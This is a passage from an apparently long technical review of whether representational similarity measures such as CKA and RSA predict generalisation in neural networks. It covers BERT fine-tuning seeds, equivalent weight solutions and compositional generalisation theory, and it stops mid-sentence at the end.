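| Average of all 12 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

In layer 7, similarity to the best run accounts for about 43% of the variance in the accuracy ranks. That is substantial for a score that uses no HANS sentences, but a prediction for any single run could still be far off.

The correlations peak in the middle layers, whereas Brown and colleagues found the difference in the last three. Both findings could be right, because the final layers may vary between runs for many reasons unrelated to word overlap. That variation would weaken a correlation across all 100 runs even if the two extreme groups differed on average. Brown and colleagues also recorded each layer's output before it was added to the layer's input, which may affect where the difference appears. Even so, a correlation of 0.66 in layer 7 casts doubt on their conclusion that the runs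 diverge only in the final layers.

### Where similarity fails to predict generalisation

Ding and colleagues obtained much weaker results with networks that did not share their pretraining. They trained 100 versions of a smaller BERT, combining ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds, and tested them on sentences containing antonyms and sentences that require reasoning about numbers. They also trained 100 small image classifiers from different seeds and tested them on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog. The table gives Spearman correlations averaged over layers and, for the image classifiers, also over the kinds of corruption.

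| Unfamiliar test | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared pretraining | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Antonyms, separate pretraining | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Numbers, separate pretraining | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.06 | Not computed |

On the number test, the correlations were not significantly different from zero in most layers, so no measure reliably beat chance. For the image classifiers, individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.17. A negative value means networks less similar to the best one tended to do better.

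Similarity to a good generaliser therefore predicted generalisation moderately well in the HANS experiment and weakly or not at all in the others. Ding and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. Accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on HANS but varied less on the other tests, which left less variation to predict. Separate pretraining may also create many differences between representations that are unrelated to the test. If the second explanation is right, HANS was a favourable case because its runs had identical weights until fine-tuning began.

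The correlations were much higher when the researchers varied the layer as well as the seed. They pretrained BERT ten times and trained a probe on each of the 12 layers in every copy. A probe is a simple classifier that receives only one layer's activations. On two language tasks, a layer's representational distance from the best layer correlated at 0.76 to 0.91 with the difference in their probe accuracy. But depth strongly affects both the representation and probe accuracy, so this is a much easier test than telling apart networks with the same depth and training data.

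### Changes that CKA misses

CKA's low correlation in layer 12 may be related to its weak response to directions with small variance. Ding and colleagues removed the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which the activation vectors vary, ordered by how much variance each accounts for. With all the components present, a probe classified the sentiment of film reviews with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

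They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between two copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds.

| Measure | Components removed before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA registered the loss, more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing had gone.

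Suppose a layer has 100 principal components, one with variance 100 and the rest with variance 1. Removing the 99 small components removes about half of the total variance, but CKA between the original and the reduced layer is still 0.995, because CKA weights each component by the square of its variance. The squared Procrustes distance between the two, after scaling both matrices to norm 1, is 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 2. If generalisation depended on one of the small components, CKA would barely change according to whether a network had it.

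Projection-weighted CCA was the most sensitive measure here, but also the most affected by the random seed. It placed the seventh layers of two BERT copies further apart than it placed the seventh layer of one copy from any other layer of that copy. Ding and colleagues initially regarded this sensitivity to the seed as a flaw, but changed their view after the HANS results showed that some of the variation between seeds reflected how well the runs generalised.

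### Newer tests of the link

Combining several layers can improve the predictions. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) convert each layer's similarity matrix into the transition probabilities of a random walk, in which steps between similar inputs are more likely. They multiply the matrices of several layers and use CKA to compare the products for two networks. The multiplication favours relations between inputs that persist across layers. On the difficult tests of Ding and colleagues, this method raised the best correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers, although 0.20 is still too weak to be of much use.

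One ReSi test compares networks that differ only in their random seed. In this test, CKA's correlation with differences in ordinary test accuracy was 0.48 for SmolLM2, a newer language model, but −0.20 for VGG19, an older image classifier. The RSA score's correlations for the same two networks were 0.39 and −0.35. The multi-layer version of CKA reached 0.58 for SmolLM2 and 0.43 for BERT, but only 0.17 for ResNet18, where ordinary CKA reached 0.36. The best choice of layers also differed between tests, so a researcher would need a way to choose them in advance.

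Representational similarity can be better at predicting whether two networks give the same answers than whether they are equally accurate. Klabunde and colleagues found that for BERT, neither CKA nor the RSA score tracked differences in accuracy, but they had correlations of 0.48 and 0.44, respectively, with differences in the networks' output probabilities. This makes sense because two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs. For ResNet18, however, CKA did slightly worse on outputs than on accuracy.

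Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, a study from May 2026, challenge the idea that networks become more alike as they generalise better. They trained identical networks on separate datasets and measured how well an input's nearest neighbour in one representation predicted which inputs were close to it in another. For a network with two linear layers, they derived a formula. Suppose that the correct answer is a weighted sum of d input numbers plus random noise, and that each network sees n examples. Let α = n/d, and let s be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. Under simplifying assumptions, the correlation between the directions that two networks learn is

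ρ = s / (s + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1, and ρ = αs / (s + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

A stronger signal always increases the agreement, but more data can reduce it, because ρ falls to zero at the interpolation threshold, α = 1. At this threshold, a network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly, including the noise. The networks then fit different noise and end up with unrelated representations.

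With s = 5, the formula gives ρ = 0.36 at α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.50 at α = 1.2. Over the same range, the standard formula for the test error of such networks gives an increase from 0.7 to 1.0 times the signal's variance. The networks with more data therefore agree more with one another but generalise worse.

Umar and Laio also point out that when data are scarce, networks trained on a stronger signal agree more with one another but have larger errors. This example is less convincing, because a stronger signal has more variance to predict, which leaves room for larger errors. If we divide the error by the signal's variance, the networks trained on the stronger signal do better.

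The pattern also appeared in small convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10. Agreement was lowest near the interpolation threshold. It fell as the researchers randomised more of the labels, which fits the earlier finding that memorising networks are less similar to each other. So agreement between runs may indicate noisy labels, but it is not a general measure of generalisation.

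It is even harder to predict from a pretrained representation how a network will generalise after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seed. The training data described geometric relations between 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving their coordinates. The researchers then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between cities that were all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, and tested it on questions that mixed the two regions.

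The networks' final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Geometric summaries of the pretrained representations hardly correlated with this accuracy. A linear probe on the pretrained networks predicted it better. The 10% of networks that the probe ranked highest included 7 of the 15 that later scored at least 30%, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

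## Networks with the same behaviour but different similarity matrices

Networks that behave identically can have different similarity matrices, which may be one reason why similarity scores predict generalisation so unevenly. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025), Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe work out exactly how much the matrix can vary without changing the output of a network with two linear layers. Other recent papers argue that similar representations guarantee similar function, or that hard tasks leave representations little room to vary. The results are compatible only because they rest on different assumptions.

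### Changing the matrix but not the output

A two-layer linear network computes y = W₂W₁x, where x is the input, W₁x is the hidden activation vector and y is the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. But the hidden vector is now QW₁x, so the dot product of the hidden vectors for two inputs x and x′ becomes xᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁x′ instead of xᵀW₁ᵀW₁x′. Rotations and reflections do not change the similarity matrix, because they satisfy QᵀQ = I, but any other Q can change it.

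Suppose the photographs of a cat by day (a), a cat at night (b) and a dog at night (c) are each represented by two numbers. The first is 1 for a cat, the second is 1 for darkness, and the network has to output both. The simplest solution passes the numbers through unchanged, with W₁ = W₂ = I. We can also triple the activation of either hidden unit and divide its outgoing weights by three.

| Version | a | b | c | Cosine of a and b | Cosine of b and c |
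|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| First unit tripled | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Second unit tripled | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The cosine of a and c is 0 in every version. Tripling the first unit groups the photographs by animal, and tripling the second groups them by lighting. The RSA score between these two versions is only 0.14 and their CKA is 0.45, although they compute the same function. No activation is negative, so the example also works with rectified linear units (ReLUs).

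If the network only had to name the animal, the second unit's outgoing weight could be zero. Its activation could then be a thousand times larger without changing the answer, and the similarity matrix would reflect almost nothing but lighting.

### Four classes of solution

Braun, Grant and Saxe consider every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible squared error on the training data. They call these pairs general linear solutions and distinguish three narrower classes by what else the weights minimise. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

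| Class | What the weights minimise besides training error | Hidden similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solution | Nothing | Varies with the weights |
| Least-squares solution | The size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Varies with the weights |
| Minimum representation-norm solution | The size of the hidden activations on the training inputs plus the size of W₂ | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm solution | The size of W₁ plus the size of W₂ | Unique |

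Least-squares solutions all have the same overall map, but they can divide it between the two layers in many ways. In the last two classes, solutions differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden layer, which do not change the similarity matrix.

Braun, Grant and Saxe call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine its similarity matrix. They call it task-agnostic if the matrix also depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the network has.

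Their formula implies that, if the network can fit its targets exactly, the similarity matrix of the minimum representation-norm solution is the matrix square root of the targets' dot-product matrix. In the example, b then has a cosine of 0.61 with both a and c, so neither animal nor lighting dominates, and a and c have a cosine of −0.27 with each other. The similarity matrix of the minimum weight-norm solution reflects the similarities among the inputs as well as those among the targets.

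To show how much a task-agnostic representation can differ from the structure of its task, the researchers used 16 items, such as a pea, that belong to a hierarchy of categories. The inputs were random vectors, and the targets listed each item's categories. In one solution that fitted the task, the hidden activations formed a picture of an elephant, and the similarity matrix did not reflect the hierarchy at all. The similarity matrix of the minimum representation-norm solution showed the hierarchy clearly.

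Another experiment moved networks at random among equivalent solutions and tracked their RSA scores. Scores between task-specific networks stayed constant. But a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function, because each class has its own unique similarity matrix. Linear regression from one network's activations to another's did not solve the problem, because its success depended more on the classes of the two solutions than on whether they computed the same function.

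### What favours a task-specific representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe prove that a two-layer linear network can perform well on new data, or be robust to noisy inputs, without having representations that reflect the task.

Adding random noise with variance σ² to each input number raises the expected training loss by (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖², where ‖·‖² is the size defined above. This increase depends only on the overall map W₂W₁, so inserting Q and Q⁻¹ does not change it. Robustness to input noise therefore selects least-squares solutions, whose hidden layers can still vary.

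Noise in the weights has a different effect. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss rises in proportion to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

plus a constant, where X holds the training inputs. Errors in the second layer's weights multiply the hidden activations, so large activations amplify them. Errors in the first layer's weights pass through W₂, so large outgoing weights amplify those. The sum is smallest for minimum representation-norm solutions, which are task-specific.

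In the photograph example, the sum is 4 + 2 = 6 for the original version and 20 + 1.1 = 21.1 for either tripled version. The minimum sum is 5.5. Both tripled versions answer perfectly, but they are much more fragile than the original.

Artificial networks rarely have noisy weights in ordinary use. But many training procedures include weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, which favours the minimum weight-norm solution in these linear networks. Starting from small weights also tends to produce task-specific representations. A similarity matrix may therefore resemble the task as much because of these training settings as because of the architecture.

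### Input directions that training never covered

For studies of generalisation, the most important result is that networks with identical similarity matrices on the training data can behave differently on new data. Suppose each photograph comes with a third number, which is 1 if it shows snow and 0 otherwise, and no training photograph shows snow. The first-layer weights for snow are then always multiplied by zero during training, so they can take any value without changing any hidden activation or output on the training photographs. Two networks that differ only in these weights would have identical similarity matrices on those photographs, but snow in a new photograph might leave one network's output unchanged and push the other's towards "dog".

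Braun, Grant and Saxe prove a more general result for networks that fit the training data. The ones with the lowest error on a second dataset compute the least-squares map plus a term that acts only in directions absent from the training inputs, so the training activations carry no information about that term. Low error on the second dataset also doesn't restrict how the hidden layer arranges the training inputs, so networks that generalise well can have task-agnostic representations.

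"Never covered" has a strict meaning here. It refers to directions that no weighted sum of training inputs can produce, and some OOD inputs do not involve any. Suppose that colours and letters each have their own entries in the input code, and that a network trains on a red d, a blue b and a blue d. Then

red b = red d + blue b − blue d.

In a linear network, the hidden vector for the unseen red b is the same combination of the hidden vectors for the three familiar inputs, so the training activations do determine how the network handles red b.

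Nonlinear networks can generalise differently even when their similarity matrices for the training inputs are identical. For example, a ReLU unit could add the entries for "red" and "b" and subtract 1.5. It would output 0 for all three training inputs, because none of their sums exceeds 1, but 0.5 for the red b. The unit adds nothing to the similarity matrix of the training inputs, yet its outgoing weights could completely change the answer on the new combination. A researcher who wants to explain systematic generalisation should therefore include the new combinations when computing the matrix.

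### The same freedom in ReLU networks

Nobody has fully described all equivalent solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun, Grant and Saxe tested particular changes on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs, trained from small starting weights to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Before any changes, the similarity matrix clearly reflected the ten digits.

In one test, researchers adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned each training image the same digit as before. The test preserved only these predicted labels, so the network's exact outputs and its predictions for new images could have changed.

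Their other changes were stricter. Three of them preserve the network's output for every input:

- rescaling units, as in the photograph example
- adding "nuisance" units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero
- duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies

A fourth change affected the first-layer weights only in directions the training images never covered, so the outputs on those images stayed the same. Such changes were enough to produce a task-agnostic similarity matrix.

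The next tests added noise to the images or weights of eight networks with different starting weights. Noise in the images harmed only the networks with altered weights in uncovered directions. Noise in the weights harmed the networks with rescaled, nuisance or duplicate units faster than the originals, though the effect was smaller for duplicate units because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error. These results agree with the linear theory, although the tests used small networks and an easy dataset.

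Training can reach quite different solutions if researchers encourage it to, even if it would never produce an elephant. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* trained networks one after another, penalising each for activity that a linear map could predict from that of earlier networks. The later networks solved the same tasks with different geometry and without the stable fixed points described earlier. A low similarity score cannot distinguish this case, where the difference in geometry accompanied a real difference in mechanism, from tripling a unit, which changes only the scale.

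Special penalties are not always needed to make networks with the same behaviour differ internally. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks, and report that networks that perform equally well can still differ greatly inside.

### A ring of four units

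Rescaling and nuisance units leave obvious signs, such as very large activations or outgoing weights of zero. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, from May 2026, Farhad Pashakhanloo and Jacob Zavatone-Veth describe a change that leaves no such signs. The inputs are points on a circle, such as the possible directions of an arrow. Four units have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or 0 if that cosine is negative. The four preferred directions can rotate together by an angle φ.

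At φ = 0, an input at 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees activates exactly one unit, so the four activation vectors are perpendicular. At φ = 45 degrees, each of these inputs activates two units at 0.71, and neighbouring inputs share one of them. In general, the similarity matrix is

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0°** | 1 | ρ | 0 | ρ |
| **90°** | ρ | 1 | ρ | 0 |
| **180°** | 0 | ρ | 1 | ρ |
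| **270°** | ρ | 0 | ρ | 1 |

where ρ = sin φ cos φ. This entry rises from 0 at φ = 0 to 0.5 at φ = 45 degrees.

A linear readout can recover the input perfectly at every φ if its weights rotate with the units' preferred directions. Suppose each unit's outgoing weights equal its preferred direction. A pair of opposite units, with preferred directions w and −w, then contributes (w·x)w, whichever unit is active. The two pairs lie at right angles, so their contributions add up to x.

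The turn affects the two measures differently. CKA between the networks at φ = 0 and φ = 45 degrees is 0.82. The RSA score on these four inputs is 1 for any two values of φ strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, because ρ changes in all four places at once. At φ = 0 the score is undefined, since all the off-diagonal entries are the same. The RSA score can fall below 1 with other inputs. For inputs at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the middle one has a cosine of 0.5 with the first and 0.75 with the last at φ = 0, and these values are reversed at φ = 30 degrees. The middle input is therefore more similar to the last input in one network and to the first in the other, and the RSA score between the two networks is 0.79.

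The equivalence holds for tasks that treat all directions alike. If a task gives upright arrows a special meaning, the choice of φ can matter.

The effect shrinks quickly as units are added. For units that each respond to half the circle, the largest variation in cosine similarity is 0.5 with four units, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with 16. But the number of distinct units can be much smaller than the width of the layer. In one simulation, noisy training lined up 15 units along four directions. In another, a penalty on activations left only four units active.

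Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of a handwritten character. These networks developed a rough version of the ring. The CKA between two networks tended to fall as the difference between their values of φ grew, with a correlation of −0.91. How well a network reproduced the images was almost uncorrelated with φ (0.03). The correction for input similarity described earlier cannot remove this effect in general.

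### Similar matrices from different features

Dujmović and colleagues warn that networks that rely on different features can also have similar matrices if those features vary together in the stimuli, as redness and ripeness did in the apple example. Suppose one network responds only to the length of an animal's legs and another only to how sandy the background is. If four photographs have leg lengths of 1, 2, 6 and 7 and sandiness values of 1, 3, 7 and 8, the two networks' distances between photographs have a correlation of 0.97. If the same animals appear on backgrounds with sandiness values of 1, 8, 3 and 7, the correlation drops to −0.39.

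Subtracting pixel similarity may not remove the false match, because neither feature need have much influence on the pixel distances.

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) report a related case with MNIST. They trained 20 ordinary convolutional networks and 20 with an extra objective that made hidden units specialise in particular digits. Both groups classified about 98.5% of the digits correctly. The RSA score was 0.958 between ordinary networks and 0.961 between ordinary and specialised networks, and CKA was 0.976 for both comparisons. But on heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% accuracy and the specialised ones 28.2%.

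RSA did not detect the specialisation, which is unsurprising because a rotation can turn specialised units into mixed ones without changing the matrix. The difference on blurred digits is more relevant here because it concerns OOD generalisation, but it is small, at only about twice its standard error.

### Why similar representations can still guarantee similar function

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove a result that seems to contradict these examples: representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, though not necessary. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two layers' representations of an input X, and let Y be the correct answer. The layers are functionally similar for this task if neither adds any information about Y to what the other provides:

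I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

Two layers are representationally similar if they have the same information about the input X. They then also have the same information about any answer Y that depends only on the input, because Y is a function of X. The converse is false, since two layers can have the same information about the animal in an image while only one of them records the lighting.

The apparent conflict with Braun, Grant and Saxe arises partly because "functional" is used in two senses. Braun, Grant and Saxe compare what networks output, while Almudévar and Ortega compare what an ideal readout could extract. Two networks with the same hidden layer but different output weights W₂ can therefore give opposite outputs for every input and still be functionally similar in Almudévar and Ortega's sense.

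The other difference is which maps between layers are allowed. Almudévar and Ortega also give a version of their theorem for a limited family of maps, such as linear ones. The two tripled versions of the photograph network are representationally similar if all linear maps are allowed, because stretching the units turns one into the other, but not if only rotations and uniform scaling are allowed. CKA is close to the stricter standard, so it gives them a low score. Almudévar and Ortega found that scores based on rotation and uniform scaling accounted for 94% of the variance in CKA scores and 91% in RSA scores among fully connected networks.

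They tested the theorem on 58 image models with 14 architectures, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. To measure functional similarity, they stitched one network's early layers to another's later ones and divided the stitched network's accuracy by the second network's own accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, the chance of a ratio above 0.95 also approached 1, but high ratios were also common when representational similarity was low. Functional similarity was consistently higher for sorting photographs into 20 broad classes than into 100 fine ones.

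The experiments compared convolutional and fully connected networks only within each family, so they do not show whether the relationship holds between the two families, and they did not include transformers. The theorem also requires the information to be completely equal, which a high but imperfect CKA does not establish.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, deal with imperfect matches. Suppose a linear map predicts network 2's activations from network 1's with a mean squared error of A. Let R be network 2's own mean squared error on the task, and let κ limit how strongly its later layers can amplify a change in their input. The error of the best stitched network is then at most

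(√R + κ√A)².

With R = 0.04, A = 0.01 and κ = 1, the bound is 0.09. With κ = 10 it is 1.44, so even a good match guarantees little if the later layers are very sensitive. If the later layers meet further conditions, the same expression also limits how much worse network 1 can perform than network 2.

Insulla and colleagues describe A as a measure of misalignment between kernels, and note that good alignment implies good stitching but not the reverse. However, A differs from one minus CKA. In the photograph example, CKA is only 0.45, but A is zero because tripling a unit is a linear map. The bound is therefore not necessarily weak when CKA is low.

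Both R and A are averages over a distribution of inputs, so a researcher who wants a bound for crowded scenes must measure both on crowded scenes.

### Whether hard tasks force networks to converge

In *Contravariance Theory* (August 2026), Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi argue that much of this freedom disappears when networks solve hard tasks without spare units. If the inputs to two networks' units, before the nonlinear function is applied, are related by an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) at two successive layers, the individual units must match one to one, apart from scaling.

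The proof for ReLU networks relies on the bend in each unit's output, which is flat below the unit's threshold and sloped above it. This puts a bend in the next layer's response. An affine map can stretch a bend but cannot remove it or move it to different inputs. The bends in the two networks must therefore occur at the same inputs, and each bend identifies a unit.

This applies only to units whose nonlinearity the task uses, meaning that inputs fall on both sides of the threshold and later layers respond to the difference. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number m of such units that a layer needs. In a layer of d units, at least a fraction m/d must have a counterpart in the other network. For example, if a task needs at least 60 such units and the layer has 100, at least 60 of the 100 must match.

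By a second theorem, if two minimal networks (those with no redundant units) agree up to an affine map at a late layer, their units must also match in the earlier layers. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights.

The earlier examples are consistent with these theorems. Linear networks have no bends, so the theorems do not restrict them. In a ReLU network, most choices of Q no longer preserve the output, because the ReLU comes between Q and Q⁻¹. The networks in the MNIST experiment contain nuisance and duplicate units, so they are not minimal, as the theorems require.

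The theorem does not guarantee any matches for the ring, because reproducing a point on a circle needs no bends (m = 0). Two units could compute x₁ + 2 and x₂ + 2, which are always positive, and the next layer could subtract the 2s.

Two networks can have perfectly matching units and still get a low RSA score. The theorem allows matching units to differ in scale, as in the tripled versions that scored 0.14. Having nine copies of a unit would affect the similarity matrix in the same way as tripling it. Yamins and Nayebi concede that such task-irrelevant variation can completely dominate raw RSA and CKA. They propose separating out the core of each similarity matrix that reflects the task and comparing only the cores.

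They predict that among networks that perform well, linear regression scores should track behaviour better than raw RSA or CKA. An earlier comparison found the opposite, which they attribute to the many random, poorly performing networks it included. Their prediction still needs testing, as does the assumption that trained networks are close to minimal. In transformers, the unit-by-unit match does not extend to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

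### Assumptions that decide between the results

Whether a difference between two similarity matrices reflects a difference in computation depends mainly on how training restricted the weights. In linear networks, a penalty that makes the solution unique up to rotation is enough to ensure that it does. In ReLU networks, the units must be necessary for the task and their scales must be comparable. Weight decay helps keep the scales comparable, because a rescaled unit usually has larger weights than it needs. Without such restrictions, a low similarity score between a GRU and a transformer could come from activations that neither network uses.

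Inferring similar generalisation from similar matrices requires other assumptions. Either the match must be nearly perfect, or later layers must not amplify the remaining difference. The match must also hold on the inputs of interest, not just the training inputs. Finally, the networks' own readouts must use the information equally well, since the usable-information theorem concerns an ideal readout.

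A researcher can easily check whether a ranking of architectures depends on the scale of individual units. In a ReLU network, tripling the activations of randomly chosen units and dividing their outgoing weights by three leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If recomputing the scores then changes the ranking, the ranking cannot explain why one architecture generalises better.

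## Testing whether internal structure causes generalisation

If networks whose similarity matrices lie closer to some reference matrix also generalise better, the structure that the closeness score measures may be the cause. But a third factor may have produced both the closeness and the better generalisation, as width may have done in the experiment by Morcos and colleagues. The score may also respond to something incidental, such as the average level of similarity, which could account for much of the ranking in the gCOG study.

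An experiment can test whether internal structure causes generalisation by changing the structure while keeping the training data, the architecture and everything else fixed. Generalisation should then change only if it depends on the structure. Changing the representational similarity score is not enough, because rescaling units in a ReLU network can change the score without changing any of the network's outputs.

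Few studies come close to this ideal. Some use theory to work out how a network with a given geometry must behave. Others push the representation towards a particular structure and see whether generalisation improves.

### Adding up familiar parts

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) prove a limit on systematic generalisation in kernel models, where the representation is fixed and training changes only the output weights. Their inputs consist of separate parts, such as a colour and a letter. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so a red d is as similar to a red b as to a blue d. If the input code has this property, so does the representation in an infinitely wide network with random weights.

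Such a layer is equivalent to one with separate units for each colour, each letter and each combination of the two. The output weights start at zero, and a weight changes only if its unit is active for some training input. If the training set contains no red b, the weight for that combination stays at zero, and the response to a red b is

f(red b) = f₁(red) + f₂(b),

where f₁ and f₂ are the values that the parts acquired in training. For training inputs there is a third term for the combination, which allows the model to fit any set of training answers.

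Suppose the training set consists of a red d, a blue d and a blue b. Each colour and letter is worth some points, and the task is to output their total. If red is worth 3, blue 1, d 2 and b 5, the training answers are 5, 3 and 6. If we ignore the combination units for now, the responses follow the earlier equation, red b = red d + blue b − blue d, which gives the correct answer, 5 + 6 − 3 = 8.

Now suppose that red matches d and blue matches b, and the task is to output 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other. The training answers are 1, −1 and 1. The same calculation gives 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3 for the red b, so the model wrongly classifies it as a match. Combination units make this number smaller but never negative.

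Lippl and Stachenfeld's example of an impossible task is transitive equivalence. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another. The model learns from some of the pairs and has to infer the rest, for instance that A matches C because both match B. If the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all new, the model's response to each is the sum of one value per item, such as f₁(A) + f₂(C) for AC. The responses to AC and DF then have the same total as the responses to AF and DC, f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F). The correct answers require the first total to be positive and the second to be negative, so no choice of values works. In a ranking task, by contrast, the model can infer that A beats C from A beats B and B beats C, because it can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other.

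The points task and the matching task use the same inputs, so the layer has the same similarity matrix in both. A researcher could not predict from this matrix alone that the model would succeed at one task and fail at the other. They would also need the correct answers and the list of combinations in the training set.

### How the geometry distorts the answers

Even on tasks that a sum can solve, the combination units cause errors. Training spreads the answer over all the active units, so part of it goes to the combination units, which contribute nothing on new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. Its size depends on three entries of the dot-product matrix. Let K₂ be the similarity of inputs that share both parts, K₁ that of inputs that share one, and K₀ that of inputs that share none. The share of the representation devoted to each part is then

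S = (K₁ − K₀) / (K₂ − K₀).

It is 0.5 if the layer has no combination units, and it approaches 0 as they come to dominate.

In their version of the points task, each part has a value from −4 to 4, and the training set contains every pair in which at least one part has one of p chosen values. If the chosen values average zero, the response to every new pair is the correct total multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

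With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 2/3, so the model outputs 4 when the total is 6. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89.

An RSA score could miss this. If the sample contains each combination once, the off-diagonal entries of the similarity matrix take only the values K₁ and K₀. Any two layers of this kind therefore have an RSA score of 1, provided that sharing a part makes inputs more similar in both. Suppose K₂ = 1 and K₀ = 0 in both layers, while K₁ is 0.5 in the first and 0.2 in the second. With p = 1, m is 1 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, so for a new pair worth 4 points, the first layer gives 4 and the second gives 1. Telling the layers apart requires K₂, which is on the diagonal, and the RSA score leaves out the diagonal.

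With three parts, the model can also use pairs of parts that it has seen together. In one task, a context determines which of two features decides the answer. The model can solve this by assigning a value to each combination of context and feature. But in the hardest version, the context alone predicts two-thirds of the training answers, and many models rely on that shortcut and memorise the remaining cases. Depending on the layer's geometry, a model classifies either all or none of the new combinations correctly.

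In a network with random weights, the depth and activation function determine the representational geometry. Very deep ReLU networks represent only whole combinations, so they act as lookup tables. For this simple class of models, the theory therefore explains how architecture determines representation and how representation determines generalisation.

### Tests in trained networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested the theory on networks in which training changed every layer. They put images side by side, using MNIST digits for convolutional networks and CIFAR-10 photographs for ResNets and vision transformers. They treated each image's category as one part.

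The geometry in the convolutional networks could also be manipulated by changing the distance between digits. A convolutional filter covers a small area, so it responds more readily to combinations of digits that are close together. Moving the digits apart increased S in an intermediate layer and, as the formula predicts, brought the answers for new combinations closer to the correct totals. Accuracy on familiar combinations did not change systematically, so the task had not just become easier. ResNets and vision transformers showed the same trend, though it was much weaker in the transformers. Larger training sets also helped. On the context task, all three kinds of network did better than chance in the easier versions and worse than chance in the hardest, as they would if they had learned the shortcut.

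Moving the digits changes the inputs as well as the representation, so it does not isolate the effect of structure. A researcher could run a cleaner test by keeping the images the same, freezing a layer's weights, strengthening or weakening the part of its activations that encodes combinations, and retraining only the output weights.

The theory gives no quantitative bounds for trained deep networks. Its impossibility result does not extend to them either, because the limit comes from the fixed geometry and training can remove it. In the preprint of the same paper, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) show that networks that change their hidden layers can solve transitive equivalence, which they attribute to a tendency to learn low-dimensional representations.

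*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) extends the theory to rules with exceptions. A model learns a ranking from neighbouring pairs, but one extra pair contradicts it and creates a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. The outcome depends on how strongly training penalises large weights and on the share of the representation devoted to combinations, which is 1 − 2S. If this share is 0, the model ranks new pairs outside the loop correctly but cannot learn the exception, and if it is 1, the model learns the exception but cannot rank new pairs. Between these extremes it can do both, but some geometries produce systematic errors on pairs from opposite sides of the loop. Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned pretrained language models on such rankings and found that they mostly followed the rule but made the kinds of mistakes predicted by the theory,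 which is about fixed representations. This is better evidence that internal structure causes generalisation than a correlation with overall accuracy, because a third factor such as better training would not obviously produce the same errors.

### What generalising to every combination requires

The kernel theory starts from a geometry and derives behaviour. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, go in the opposite direction and ask what geometry a model must have if it generalises to all combinations of its concepts. Their encoder turns an image into a vector, and a linear readout then classifies each concept, such as the animal or the lighting. They require three properties:

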